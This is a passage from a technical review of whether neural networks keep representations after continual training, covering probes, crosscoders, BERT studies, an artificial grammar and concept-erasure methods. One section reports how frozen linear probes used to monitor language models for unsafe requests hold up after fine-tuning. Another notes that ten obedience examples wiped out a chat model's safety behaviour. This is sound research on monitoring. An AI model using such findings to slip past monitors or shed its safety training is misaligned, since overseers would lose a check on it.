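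Another weakness of the labels "retained" and "recovered" is that they depend on how often a unit is active, not on which images activate it. A unit that used to respond to bison could switch to responding to an equal number of car images and still count as retained. Filus and colleagues inspected the nine images that most strongly activated selected units and found mostly the same motifs before and after, although the images for one bison unit came to include a girl in a sombrero.

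This analysis also depends on an autoencoder fitted only to the earlier checkpoint, so it has no units for features the network learned later. It may also respond unpredictably to representations unlike those it was fitted to, so a unit can stop activating just because the layer rotated. Filus and colleagues required the autoencoder to reproduce more than 60% of the variance in the original representations, which could leave much of the detail untested. Their results were stable across random seeds and autoencoder settings, but most of these checks used LwF on the two-task tiny-ImageNet sequence, where there was little forgetting.

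### Rotation, fading and overlap

Masip and colleagues describe forgetting as two kinds of change to the vector that encodes a feature. The vector can rotate, which may make it overlap with other features' vectors, or shrink, which they call fading. Either change can also leave the old readouts misaligned with it.

Their tractable model has features that are known in advance. An input x activates feature i by an amount f_i, the layer encodes the feature along the vector φ_i, and a reader with weights w computes the output

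ŷ = w · Σ_i f_i φ_i.

When the network trains on a new task with correct outputs y and step size η, the average change to a feature vector in one step is

Δφ_i = −η · E[(ŷ − y) f_i] · w,

where E is the average over the new task's inputs. Each feature moves along the new reader's weights, by an amount that depends on how its activity coincides with the reader's errors.

A feature that is never active in the new task has f_i = 0, so its vector doesn't change, except that weight decay can still shrink it. A feature that is active but unhelpful is at greater risk, because the errors keep changing its vector and preserving it doesn't improve performance on the new task. With several readers, the vector changes in several directions at once.

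Masip and colleagues tested the model with 80 features in a layer of 20 units, on five artificial tasks in sequence. They varied how many features the tasks shared and whether shared features played the same role in each task. The losses below are fractions of the original score.

| Features shared between tasks | Role in the new task | Loss, original readers | Loss, refitted probes |
|---|---|---|---|
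| Half | Unrelated | 26% | 12% |
| All | The same | 21% | Near 0% |
| All | Opposite | 33% | 16% |

In the second row, further training made the feature vectors longer, so the original readers' outputs were too large. Refitted probes corrected the scale and lost almost nothing. In the third row, the vectors also grew longer and the features' allocated capacity rose, but refitted probes still lost 16%, so allocated capacity isn't a reliable substitute for a probe.

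A linear readout can be perfect even when a feature's vector isn't at right angles to all the others, and later layers can sometimes repair a loss of capacity, though Masip and colleagues state that neither is possible. Capacity measures how cleanly a reader pointing along a feature's own direction can detect that feature. If one feature lies along (1, 0) and another along (0.6, 0.8), the first has a capacity of 0.74, but a reader with weights (1, −0.75) gives 1 for the first feature and 0 for the second. If the first vector fades to (0.5, 0), its capacity falls to 0.41, but doubling the reader's weights restores a perfect readout. When 80 features share 20 units, though, no reader can cancel all the other features, so overlap does damage the readout.

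Adding layers to the model made forgetting much worse. In deeper versions, even tasks that shared no features interfered with each other, which the analysis of a single layer doesn't predict.

### A vision transformer over five tasks

Masip and colleagues trained a small vision transformer on CIFAR-10, two classes at a time. The features of a real network aren't known in advance, so they used a crosscoder to find them. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder fitted to several checkpoints together. The checkpoints share one list of features, but each has its own vector for every feature. Researchers can therefore follow a feature's vector from task to task without relying on a list of features from a single checkpoint.

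For each task, the researchers followed the five features that mattered most to the answers. As the network learned later tasks, the features' vectors became shorter but didn't overlap much more. To test whether misalignment could explain the drop in accuracy, they built new heads from the features' current vectors, weighted by their original importance. Accuracy recovered for the first task but only marginally for the others, and they conclude that the shortening of the vectors caused most of the drop.

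That conclusion is tentative. A head built from five features may fail because the old task needed more than five. The case study also lacks a refitted probe, which could compensate for features that had only faded. The crosscoder's training penalises long vectors, especially for features that only some checkpoints use, so it may have exaggerated the shrinkage. With a single head for all classes, the vectors shrank less and overlap increased, so the result doesn't hold even across versions of the same experiment.

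The first task was to tell dogs from trucks, and several of the features important for it seemed to respond to asphalt or grass. A class probe that keeps its score on this task might therefore be detecting backgrounds.

### Frozen probes on fine-tuned language models

People who monitor language models want to fit a probe once and keep using it after the developer updates the model. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) fitted probes to four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters to separate unsafe requests from safe ones. The requests came from XSTest, where both safe and unsafe requests contain alarming words. For example, one asks how to kill a person and another asks how to kill a Python process.

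He applied each probe unchanged to two successors of its base model: the developer's chat model and a reasoning model fine-tuned on 800,000 examples curated with a stronger model. The direction from the average safe request to the average unsafe one rotated by 17° to 35°. But the probes' AUC, the probability that a random unsafe request scores higher than a random safe one, changed by only −0.011 to +0.027.

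If a probe lost everything that turned away from the old direction, a rotation by an angle θ would leave a fraction cos θ of the separation between the classes. For the reasoning models, that would have been 0.82 to 0.86. The probes kept 0.88 to 0.98, because part of the rotation was into directions along which the requests barely vary. A shift that affects all scores equally doesn't change AUC, but it could make a monitor with a fixed alarm threshold perform worse.

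Other probes have performed worse. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* reports that their AUC on XSTest fell by roughly 8 to 10 points after researchers fine-tuned the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to refuse harmful requests. They used LoRA, which trains small matrices added to the original weights. Storing the weights at lower precision, without further training, caused no comparable drop.

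Surprisingly, these small updates did more damage than the much heavier training of Tsatsos's models. Refusal training can't be the whole explanation, since developers usually train chat models to refuse harmful requests too. Which tokens the probe reads may matter. Tsatsos averaged the activations over the last eight tokens of each request, while *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) mainly used the final token. That study also found that frozen probes decayed after LoRA fine-tuning. Refitting the probes recovered most of the lost performance, and training aimed at privacy did the most harm to probes for private information.

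*Represented but misread* (2026) provides more direct evidence about the effect of token position. Probes fitted to base models for properties such as a text's authorship still worked on the fine-tuned versions at the text's own tokens, but worked less well at the last position, where the model forms its answer. After fine-tuning, even probes refitted at that position did worse on at least one set of texts in four of six model families.

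Frozen and refitted scores can also diverge gradually. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) reports both scores for a language model during reinforcement learning on coding problems. The frozen probe's score fell at every successive checkpoint, from 0.864 to 0.714, while a refitted probe's fell to 0.792. About half of the frozen probe's loss remained after refitting. The paper cautions that the difference between the two scores doesn't separate rotation from lost information. A realigned probe at each checkpoint would show how much of the other half of the loss a single linear map could undo.

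Sparse autoencoders show the same mixed results. Tsatsos recounts that Kissane and colleagues fitted one to the base version of Mistral-7B and applied it to the chat version. By a standard measure, it preserved 98.85% of the chat model's performance at predicting the next word, compared with 99.01% for one fitted to the chat model itself. On Gemma 2B, the base model's autoencoder reconstructed the chat model's activations poorly. Galichin and colleagues found that reconstruction quality fell by only 7% to 8% across three other model families, but the old features responded in different patterns.

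## Probes in language models after further training

An image classifier turns each photograph into one vector, and its old task has a fixed list of classes. A language model computes a vector at every layer for every token (a word or part of one), and it is pretrained on text without classes. A claim that a language model kept its representations therefore means little unless it specifies a layer, a token position and a property to read there. Studies that specify these mostly find that behaviour changes sooner than the underlying representations. The most detailed evidence comes from a network with only 12.6 million parameters.

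### Layer, token and property

*LUMOS* (2026) tests whether linear probes can tell correct answers from incorrect ones. It pairs each question with one correct and one incorrect answer, takes the vector at the last token, and fits a probe at every layer. It then picks the best layer on a development set and reports the average probability that this layer's probe gives to the correct answers in the test set. A probe that called every answer correct would also score highly on this measure, so the average for incorrect answers is needed too.

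Probing only one layer, chosen in advance, can make a property look lost when it has only become unreadable at that layer. Choosing the best layer separately at each checkpoint avoids this, but it hides whether the property has moved between layers.

The token position matters because most text-generating language models process text from left to right. The vector at a token can reflect only the text up to that point, so a probe placed too early cannot detect information that comes later. *Represented but misread* found that further training can also affect positions differently.

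A probe's result also depends on the form of the answer it is trained to predict. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) criticises the use of multiple-choice probes to check whether unlearning removed sensitive knowledge. Such a probe can fail when only the ranking of a few answer options is disturbed, even if the full answer is still recoverable. The researchers instead trained a small decoder at each layer to write out the answers, and these decoders recovered content that was suppressed in the models' outputs. Such a decoder can learn much more by itself than a linear probe can, so its score needs to be compared with the score obtained on a model that never had the knowledge.

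### BERT on five text tasks

The early studies avoided most of these choices by treating language models like image classifiers. In *Can BERT Refrain from Forgetting on Sequential Tasks?*, Tao, Feng and Zhao (2023) fine-tuned BERT, an older language model that reads a whole passage at once. They trained it on five classification tasks in turn: news topics (AGNews), encyclopedia categories (DBPedia), question topics (Yahoo), and star ratings for Amazon and Yelp reviews. Each task had 115,000 training texts. A single head covered all 33 classes and read the last layer's vector for a special token at the start of the text.

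Earlier work had found that accuracy on the first task could drop to almost zero in this setting. Tao and colleagues trained BERT on five tasks in sequence, then froze it and fitted a new linear head for each task, using all of that task's training data. Average accuracy over the five tasks was between 75.2% and 76.8%, depending on the task order. A BERT trained on all five tasks together reached 78.9%.

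They also probed BERT before any fine-tuning, a baseline that many image studies lack. The last column below gives the final probe's gain over this baseline as a share of the gain from fine-tuning on the task alone.

| Task and its place in the sequence | Probe on pretrained BERT | BERT fine-tuned on this task alone | Probe after all five tasks | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBPedia, first | 86.6% | 99.3% | 99.0% | 98% |
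| AGNews, first | 80.0% | 94.5% | 90.9% | 75% |
| Yelp, first | 43.4% | 62.8% | 56.4% | 67% |
| Yahoo, second | 51.2% | 75.1% | 64.4% | 55% |

The probes still scored well above those on the pretrained model, but nearly half of the gain on Yahoo was gone. The remaining gain may not be memory of the task, because training on similar tasks could also produce it. Amazon reviews have the same labels as Yelp reviews, and the network trained on them later in that sequence. AGNews and Yahoo both involve classifying text by topic. Pretrained BERT can't replace an exclusion model because it trained on none of the five tasks.

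Tao and colleagues repeated the test on ten other pretrained models and concluded that all ended far above their pretrained baselines. But in their results for the order that starts with DBPedia and Yahoo, the two smallest versions of BERT ended slightly below the baseline on three scores. On Yahoo, the smallest version finished 18 points below its single-task accuracy and the largest 3 points below. This agrees with the image results in which larger networks lost less probe accuracy.

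The per-task probes also failed to detect overlap between tasks. After training without replay, BERT's representations of news articles and product reviews overlapped, so its shared head classified old texts as examples of the newest task. Tao and colleagues call this inter-task forgetting. Their probes test only for intra-task forgetting, in which the classes within one task merge.

They repeated the experiment with question answering, where the model has to mark the start and end of an answer in a passage. The probe scores every token in the passage as a possible start or end. As before, refitting the probe recovered much of the lost performance.

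### Grammar and meaning

A language model has abilities from pretraining as well as from the tasks it was fine-tuned on. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Forgetting in Pre-Trained Representations Through Continual Learning*, studied how further fine-tuning affects the general knowledge of language from pretraining. They fine-tuned BERT and three related models on sequences of four or six tasks, and after each task fitted probes for seven properties of sentences. Four properties were syntactic, such as whether two neighbouring words had been swapped or whether the subject was plural. The other three were semantic, such as the tense of the main verb or whether two sentences meant the same.

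For each property, they calculated

(S* − S) / S*,

where S* is the probe's accuracy on the pretrained model and S its accuracy after a task. They averaged this over the tasks in the sequence and over the properties in each group. A third measure, generality destruction, compares how well the model learns each new task with how well a fresh copy of the pretrained model learns it.

In the first order below, the model trains on Yahoo, then Yelp, then MNLI (judging whether one sentence follows from another), then CoLA (judging whether a sentence is grammatical). The second order is the reverse.

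| Model | Generality destruction, first order (points) | Syntactic loss, first order | Semantic loss, first order | Syntactic loss, reversed | Semantic loss, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.67 | 6.5% | 0.7% | 3.0% | −1.0% |
| DistilBERT | 1.61 | 18.8% | 10.0% | 15.7% | 9.3% |
| ALBERT | 3.12 | 19.7% | 10.5% | 12.0% | 7.4% |
| RoBERTa | 1.79 | 20.0% | 11.3% | 17.6% | 8.4% |

Probe scores fell more for syntax than for meaning in every model. Both drops were smaller when the grammar task, CoLA, came first. In BERT, training on CoLA raised the probe scores for all seven properties, and the later tasks then lowered them step by step.

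The percentages understate the damage because they ignore chance accuracy. If a probe for a two-class property drops from 80% to 64%, the formula gives a loss of 20%, but the probe has lost more than half of its accuracy above chance. But the figures describe only the last layer. In BERT, the changes were mostly in layers 6 to 12, so probes at a lower layer would have shown much less forgetting.

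The probes were small nonlinear networks, so the drops don't just reflect a loss of linear separability. But the probes had no control task, and one result conflicts with Tao and colleagues' findings. When Luo, Yang and colleagues probed BERT for Yahoo topics after the final task, CoLA, the score was lower than on pretrained BERT, whereas in Tao and colleagues' sequences it always stayed higher. The two studies used different task sequences and different probes.

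The study also found that improving accuracy on old tasks can harm general knowledge. In the first task order, replay raised BERT's average final accuracy from 47.8% to 67.6%, but BERT lost more syntactic and semantic knowledge than with plain fine-tuning. A version of LwF that holds the representations close to their old values preserved this knowledge, sometimes above the level in pretrained BERT, but made new tasks harder to learn. Retention of an old task and retention of pretraining knowledge therefore need separate probes.

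### Deleting rules from an artificial grammar

In natural text, it is hard to know which hidden properties a model needs. In their 2026 study of two timescales, Luo, Lee and colleagues used an artificial grammar in which every hidden property is known. Each 16-token sentence starts from a single root symbol, which turns into a pair of symbols. Each of those turns into another pair, and so on for four levels. There are 24 symbols at each level, and in the main experiment every symbol can turn into any of six synonymous pairs. No two symbols share a pair, so each sentence can be derived in only one way.

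The researchers trained a four-layer transformer to predict the next token in such sentences. They then deleted half of the pairs for every symbol and continued training it on sentences from the reduced grammar. Fine-tuning added no new rules and never explicitly penalised the deleted ones.

At first, half of the rules in the text that the network generated were ones the researchers had deleted. This share soon fell to nearly zero, starting with the rules closest to the tokens. The time it took grew as

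k^(ℓ/2),

where k is the number of pairs kept per symbol and ℓ is the level above the tokens. With three pairs kept, suppression at the root took about five times as long as at the lowest level. Luo, Lee and colleagues derive this from the size of the first training step in a simplified linear model, but they acknowledge that the derivation holds only for the lowest level.

The network's ability to process text written with the deleted rules lasted orders of magnitude longer. Given a context written with deleted rules, it could still predict a continuation written with kept ones, and replacing a kept pair with a deleted synonym hardly changed the representation. Both results eventually reversed at about the same time. Grammars with eight and ten pairs per symbol behaved similarly.

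### A probe that never trains on a deleted rule

The same study also fits a linear probe at each checkpoint. Suppose the symbol A can turn into BC or DE, and fine-tuning keeps only BC. The researchers train the probe to identify A from sentences containing BC, then test it on sentences where DE replaces BC. They use 4,096 training sentences generated entirely with kept rules, and 4,096 test sentences made by altering a different set of sentences.

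This test is stricter than refitting a probe on the old data, because a probe with labelled examples of DE could learn that DE means A even if the network treated BC and DE as unrelated. Luo, Lee and colleagues' probe can succeed only if the network still represents the two pairs in a similar way. The equivalent for images would be to fit a probe for dogs on breeds that the network still trains on and test it on breeds that have disappeared from the training data.

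The design is, however, lenient about how and where the network encodes a property. Like any refitted probe, this one isn't affected if the whole representation rotates. The researchers fit one probe to the input embedding and one after each of the four layers, and report the highest test accuracy, so a property counts as readable if any layer preserves it. They read the vector at the last token of the part of the sentence generated from the symbol, where the network first has enough text to identify the symbol.

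The probe's accuracy stayed close to 100% long after the network had stopped generating deleted rules, but later fell. Guessing among the 24 symbols would give about 4%.

A fall doesn't by itself prove that the information is gone. DE might have moved away from BC and still be easy to tell apart from everything else, in which case a probe refitted on examples of DE would succeed. But two other results suggest the loss was substantial. The network lost its ability to use deleted rules in context over the same period. From the latest checkpoint, it also relearned the rules of the three lower levels more slowly than a network with random weights learned them.

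High probe accuracy doesn't guarantee quick relearning either. Relearning began to slow while the probe's accuracy was still close to 100%, because the network assigned lower and lower probability to the deleted rules. This test used only one training run.

### Two effects of the learning rate

Luo, Lee and colleagues propose that a consistent push from the training data suppresses the behaviour, while random noise slowly wears away the representations. They trained with Adam, a common optimiser that adjusts the size of its updates so that each weight moves by roughly the learning rate η at every step. If the steps all go in the same direction, a weight moves a distance of about ηt in t steps. If their directions are random, they partly cancel, and the distance is about η√t. The number of steps needed to move a distance D is therefore

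D/η for a consistent push, and (D/η)² for random noise.

For example, at a learning rate of 0.0001, the push covers a distance of 0.01 in 100 steps and the noise covers it in 10,000. At a learning rate ten times lower, the push takes 1,000 steps and the noise takes a million.

The measurements fit this account. Over a tenfold range of learning rates, the time until the network stopped generating deleted rules was proportional to 1/η, and the time until the probe's accuracy fell was proportional to 1/η². If the same holds elsewhere, a low learning rate leaves the representations better preserved when the behaviour changes. This might also help explain why Davari and colleagues' gently trained ImageNet networks lost so much less than Kim and Han's, though those studies differ in many other ways.

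The researchers tested whether the continued pressure on deleted rules was destroying the representations. They removed that pressure by changing the loss to ignore any wrong token that was already very improbable. The network then stopped suppressing deleted rules any further, but the probe's accuracy fell just as before.

They also tried two ways of pulling the weights in a chosen direction:

- Weight decay of strength λ takes about 1/(ηλ) steps to bring the weights close to zero. When this was shorter than the time the noise needed, the probe's accuracy fell sooner, and stronger decay made it fall sooner still.
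- A pull towards the original pretrained weights had the reverse effect. A weak pull delayed the fall, and a strong one kept the probe's accuracy close to 100% for the whole run.

Neither changed how quickly the network stopped generating deleted rules. The behaviour changed with only a small movement of the weights, which even the strong pull allowed.

The main runs used no weight decay, yet the representations deteriorated. In Lanzillotta and colleagues' theory of image networks, only weight decay still affects old classes late in training. The grammar experiment shows that noise can damage unused features even without weight decay.

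The delay may have been long because the fine-tuning only required the network to stop using some of its rules. When the researchers instead replaced the rules at one level with new ones, the network quickly lost its ability to predict from that level upwards and then slowly relearned it. Image networks that train on new classes are probably closer to this case, which would fit how quickly they lose probe accuracy.

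### Two languages and two styles of code

For a test on natural text, Luo, Lee and colleagues trained a 34-million-parameter model on documents that switched at random between English and French sentences. They then fine-tuned it on English alone. Well before step 100, it had almost stopped writing French.

Here the researchers compared the model's representation of each French sentence with that of a scrambled version that kept only the first and last words in place. They did not use a linear probe. If the two representations are very similar, the model no longer distinguishes a meaningful sentence from a jumble. The similarity rose sharply only after about 100 steps. Models retrained on both languages from step 100 recovered their French almost at once, but those retrained from step 1,000 or later needed nearly as much training as a model that had never learned French. Fine-tuning on French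 instead of English gave similar results, as did replacing French with Turkish.

The order of events is the same as in the grammar experiment, but the delay is much shorter. Each fine-tuning condition also had only one run.

The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder, a pretrained model for writing programs, on Python files with a single style of indentation or text formatting. They used versions with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. The two timescales separated again, but only "in limited cases".

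### Facts that come back

Other researchers have tested retention by briefly retraining the whole model and checking what it recovers. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, invented 200,000 people, each with six attributes, including a birthday, a university and an employer. They pretrained a model on the biographies of 100,000 of these people and taught it to answer questions about them. Then they taught it about 20,000 new people.

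Accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps. At each checkpoint, the researchers fine-tuned a copy of the model on questions about half of the old people and tested it on the other half. This restored accuracy to nearly 100% at first and to 96% at the end of training on the new people. They call this kind of loss "spurious forgetting" and attribute it to a change in how the model applies its knowledge to the task.

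Every weight can change in this test, so it isn't a linear probe and can't show where or in what form the model stores a fact. But it has an advantage over most probe studies because the invented facts are arbitrary, so learning one person's birthday can't help with another's. A model that had lost the facts would score close to zero, so an exclusion model is hardly necessary.

But in the paper's best-known example, Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten examples in which it was told to obey every instruction, and its safety score fell from 100% to 0%. Ten further examples of refusals brought it back to about 99%. Refusing is a simple and general behaviour, and a model without any safety training might also learn it from ten examples. Without a test of such a model, the recovery doesn't show that the original safety training survived.

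Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, explain how a model can lose facts and later recall them. In a small transformer, training on new people moved the representations of all old facts in the same direction, towards the new answers. Recall of old facts collapsed, partly recovered without further training on old data as the model finished learning the new facts, and then slowly declined. When the researchers subtracted the average change in the model's output scores, only the slow decline remained, which came from changes that differed from fact to fact.

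A refitted probe should be able to correct for most of the common shift by adjusting its bias, so it would score well even during the collapse. Adjusting the bias can't correct for changes specific to each fact, so these could lower the probe's score.

Palit and colleagues found a similar collapse in OLMo 2, a pretrained model with 1 billion parameters. Recall of the old facts recovered during training when the new facts were arbitrary, but not when they concerned real products and their makers. In the second case, removing a single dominant direction from the update to each weight matrix restored most of the old facts. Removing a random direction of the same size had no effect.

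### Evidence from larger models

Some evidence from models with up to about 8 billion parameters now supports the general pattern that a model's behaviour changes before it loses the underlying knowledge. But the studies used different measurements. Luo, Lee and colleagues used a similarity score on their code models, Palit and colleagues edited weights, and Zheng and colleagues retrained the model. The dependence on the square of the learning rate, the effects of weight decay and the strict probe result all come from the 12.6-million-parameter grammar model.

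Newer work on sequential fine-tuning doesn't close this gap. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) includes probes of frozen representations, but only for BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. *Mechanistic Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models During Continual Fine-tuning* (2026) reports damage to the deeper layers of ten large open-weight models, based partly on CKA, which can fall even when a probe would lose no accuracy. Researchers have applied frozen concept probes to models with up to 32 billion parameters, but mostly before and after a single round of further training.

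The code experiment would suit a test of the strict probe on a larger model. Researchers could fit a probe on files indented with four spaces to detect some property of a program, such as whether a variable is a number or a string. They could then test it on the same kind of files indented with tabs, at checkpoints before and after the model stops writing tabs.

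## Whether the network still uses what the probe can read

A probe's score doesn't show whether the rest of the network uses what the probe can read. Researchers have tested this in language models by removing information from a representation and checking how the output changes, but apparently never on checkpoints from before and after continual training. Researchers studying forgetting more often retrain part of the network and measure how much accuracy returns, but a network that never learned the task might reach the same accuracy after the same retraining.

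### Properties the task never needed

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training data, every sentence was in the past tense, so tense couldn't help with the answer. In similar versions, every subject or every object was singular. They then tested whether a probe could read the property from the network's representations of new sentences, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

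| Property | Probe after ordinary training data | Probe after data with the property held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9% | 82.8% |
| Number of the subject | 79.5% | 78.8% |
| Number of the object | 76.1% | 75.5% |

Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. When the researchers started from random word vectors and trained on the full data, the probe's score for tense dropped from 82.5% to 61.4%. But the probes still did better than guessing, and holding the property constant still made little difference.

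In an artificial version, the network judged whether two strings began with the same letter, and the researchers inserted the letter c into half the strings at random. A probe identified the strings containing a c with accuracy well above chance. It was less accurate on networks with fewer units, so spare capacity may be one reason networks keep information the task doesn't require. The probes in all these tests were small nonlinear networks, so a linear probe might have found less.

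A continually trained network could keep information about an old task without using it in any of its answers. *Unforgettable Generalization in Language Models* (2024) describes a similar case, in which language models were fine-tuned on random labels to make them forget a skill. Linear probes for that skill were about as accurate afterward as before.

### Removing a property from the representation

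Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, test use by removing a property and measuring how the model's behaviour changes. They remove it with iterative nullspace projection (INLP):

1. Collect a layer's vectors for many inputs, with a label for the property.
2. Fit a linear classifier that predicts the property.
3. Remove from every vector the part that this classifier reads. For a single weight vector w, this turns h into h − (w·h / w·w) w.
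4. Fit a new classifier to the changed vectors and repeat, until the classifier does hardly better than always guessing the commonest label.
5. Pass the changed vectors through the rest of the network and compare its outputs with the original ones.

In the two-unit network, where the classifier's weights are (1, −1), one projection moves both the cat at (2, 0) and the dog at (0, 2) to (1, 1), so the classifier now gives them the same score.

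Any change to a representation can lower performance, so as a control, Elazar and colleagues also remove the same number of random directions. In a second control, they retrain the later layers while giving them the correct labels for the property. If performance recovers, the missing property explains the drop.

They applied the method to BERT's last layer. In this version, BERT could see the words it had to predict, and it got about 94% of them right before any removal.

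| Property | Probe accuracy | Commonest label | Words right after removal | Words right after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5% | 13.2% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% | 31.8% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 86.1% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
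| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes could easily read phrase boundaries, but removing that information did not hurt the network's performance. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the effect of removal, though six is a small sample. *Probing via Prompting* tested this by removing attention heads from GPT-2 and also found that probe accuracy was a poor guide to a property's importance.

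A small effect from removing a property with INLP doesn't prove that the network doesn't use it. INLP removes only what a linear classifier can read, and later layers may rebuild the property from what remains. When Elazar and colleagues removed coarse parts of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on the layers after it lost only about 6 to 13 points of accuracy.

### How to apply it before and after later tasks

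No published study appears to have run amnesic probing on checkpoints saved before and after training on later tasks. Filus and colleagues tested which old concepts a classifier could still decode, but did not remove any of them. In the artificial grammar experiment, researchers tested whether the network could still use deleted rules in context, but they didn't remove anything from its representations either.

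The obvious choice of property, the old task's class label, doesn't work well at the last layer. *LEACE* (2023) proves that a linear classifier can do no better than a constant guess exactly when every class has the same average vector. Erasing the label therefore cripples any linear head that reads the layer, whatever the network's history. (The theorem is about losses such as cross-entropy. Accuracy can stay above chance, as it did for the cats and dogs at opposite corners, whose average vectors were equal.)

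Testing a finer property at a middle layer would be more informative. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a network still uses ear shape to tell cats from dogs. After task 1, the researcher erases ear shape from that layer's vectors with a fitted projection, passes the changed vectors through the later layers and the task-1 head, and records how much the output probabilities change. After task 2, the researcher repeats the test on the same images with a newly fitted projection, because the features may have moved. Both tests need the control with random directions.

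Accuracy is a poor measure here because the old head's accuracy may already be too low to fall when the feature is removed. In the network whose units swapped places, the old head gets every animal wrong. Erasing the species gives every animal a score of zero, so random guessing would raise accuracy from 0% to 50%, even though the head had been using the feature, with the wrong sign. Elazar and colleagues also report the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the outputs before and after removal, which would detect such a change.

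The researcher could repeat the later test with a refitted head. If that head scores 90% but erasing ear shape no longer changes its score, it relies on another feature, such as fur texture. Repeating the test with the task-2 head would show whether the network uses ear shape for the new task, in which case training on that task would tend to preserve it.

### When the projection removes too much

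If the projection also damages features other than the property, a drop in performance doesn't show that the network uses the property. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that this often happens. Even if a property's own features identify it perfectly, a classifier that maximises its margin will also use features correlated with the property when they help with the hardest examples. The projection then damages those features too.

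Suppose the first unit encodes ear shape, the second encodes snout length, and the head uses only the second. Ear shape and snout length are correlated, so a probe for ear shape learns the weights (1, 1). Projecting out that direction moves an animal's representation from (3, 1) to (1, −1). This flips the sign of the snout value, so the head gives the wrong answer even though it never used ear shape. In experiments on text classifiers, Kumar and colleagues found that INLP removed more of the main task's features as the correlation grew, until the classifier performed at chance.

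INLP can also remove too much by running for many rounds. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer repeated three of the BERT tests in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025). INLP removed 779, 765 and 240 directions, some of them redundant, from vectors with only 768 dimensions. Mean projection, which removes the directions between class averages, and LEACE each needed to remove 41, 45 and 12.

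| Words right after removing | Grammatical relation | Part of speech, fine | Part of speech, coarse |
|---|---|---|---|
| The property, by INLP | 8.7% | 14.6% | 73.0% |
| As many random directions | 4.7% | 4.9% | 90.2% |
| The property, by mean projection | 79.5% | 65.4% | 86.9% |
| As many random directions | 94.0% | 93.9% | 94.1% |
| The property, by LEACE | 86.8% | 71.0% | 90.2% |
| As many random directions | 93.7% | 94.0% | 94.0% |

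With INLP, random removal did more damage than targeted removal for two of the three properties, so those tests cannot show whether BERT uses them. The other two methods pass the random-removal control every time, and their results suggest that BERT relies on grammatical relations far less than the original figures implied.

LEACE whitens the features, removes the directions correlated with the label, and undoes the whitening. Among linear methods that remove all correlation with the label, it changes the features least. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) checked for side effects and found that erasing syntax with LEACE only slightly reduced a probe's accuracy at translating single words, a task that doesn't require syntax.

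But LEACE can't separate two properties that are correlated in the data. If most of the pointed-eared animals are cats, making the average vectors for pointed and floppy ears equal also removes much of the difference between cats and dogs. The researcher would need images in which ear shape and species are unrelated. Otherwise, later training could change how much the two properties overlap in the representation, and the effect of erasure would change even if the network's use of ear shape didn't.

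The choice of removal method can also change the conclusion. In BERT, removing part-of-speech information had its largest effect at layer 6 with INLP and at layer 11 with LEACE. A comparison between checkpoints should therefore use the same method at both and report how many directions the method removed.

### Resetting the classifier

In June 2026, Trivedi and Melwani combined several recovery tests in *Catastrophic Forgetting as Accessibility Collapse*. They trained a ResNet-18 from random weights on CIFAR-100, split into ten tasks of ten classes each, without using any method to prevent forgetting. They saved a checkpoint after each task and studied the first task in detail.

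| Test on the first task | Right after the task | After all ten tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Network's own output | 54.8% | 0% |
| Probe on block 1 | 64.5% | 66.7% |
| Probe on block 2 | 64.0% | 66.3% |
| Probe on block 3 | 60.5% | 60.3% |
| Probe on block 4 | 61.6% | 46.8% |
| New linear head on the frozen backbone | not reported | 41.5% |

One paper concludes that forgetting happens mainly because the network can't access knowledge it still has. One of its three reasons is that every saved checkpoint kept its original accuracy. But a saved checkpoint doesn't change when the network trains further, so its accuracy isn't evidence about the final network.

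The "accessibility gap" is final probe accuracy minus final output accuracy, here 46.8 − 0 = 46.8 points. An output accuracy of zero is worse than guessing, and probably means that a single head covered all the classes and always predicted a recent one. *Early Learning Shapes Later Directions Of Representation Change In Continual Learning* (2026) likewise reports 0.00% accuracy on every earlier CIFAR-10 task without replay. The gap therefore includes the head's bias toward new classes. It can also be large when the network has no knowledge to access, since probes beat guessing even on untrained networks.

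Trivedi and Melwani's classifier reset adds almost no evidence independent of the probe, although they call it a stronger test. They froze the backbone and trained a new linear head on the first task's data, which is also how one fits a probe to the last layer, so the two tests use the same features and the same kind of classifier. The 5.3-point difference between the two tests' scores presumably comes from how the classifiers were fitted. A ResNet-18's head uses only the last layer's features, which conflicts with their suggestion that combining features from all layers causes interference.

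The recovery rates for the probe (76%) and the reset (75.7%) nearly match only because they have different denominators. The probe's rate is a share of the earlier probe accuracy (61.6%), while the reset's is a share of the earlier output accuracy (54.8%). Dividing both by 61.6% gives 76% for the probe and 67% for the reset. Another table in the paper gives the original output accuracy as 63.0%, which would put the reset at 66%.

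A reset would be a different test if it used only a few labelled images or also retrained some of the upper layers. Even then, it would show what new training can recover rather than what the network was using before the reset.

The paper also measures how much of the old representation's geometry remains. Its "projection energy" takes the K directions along which the old features varied most and calculates the share of the final activations' squared length that lies along them:

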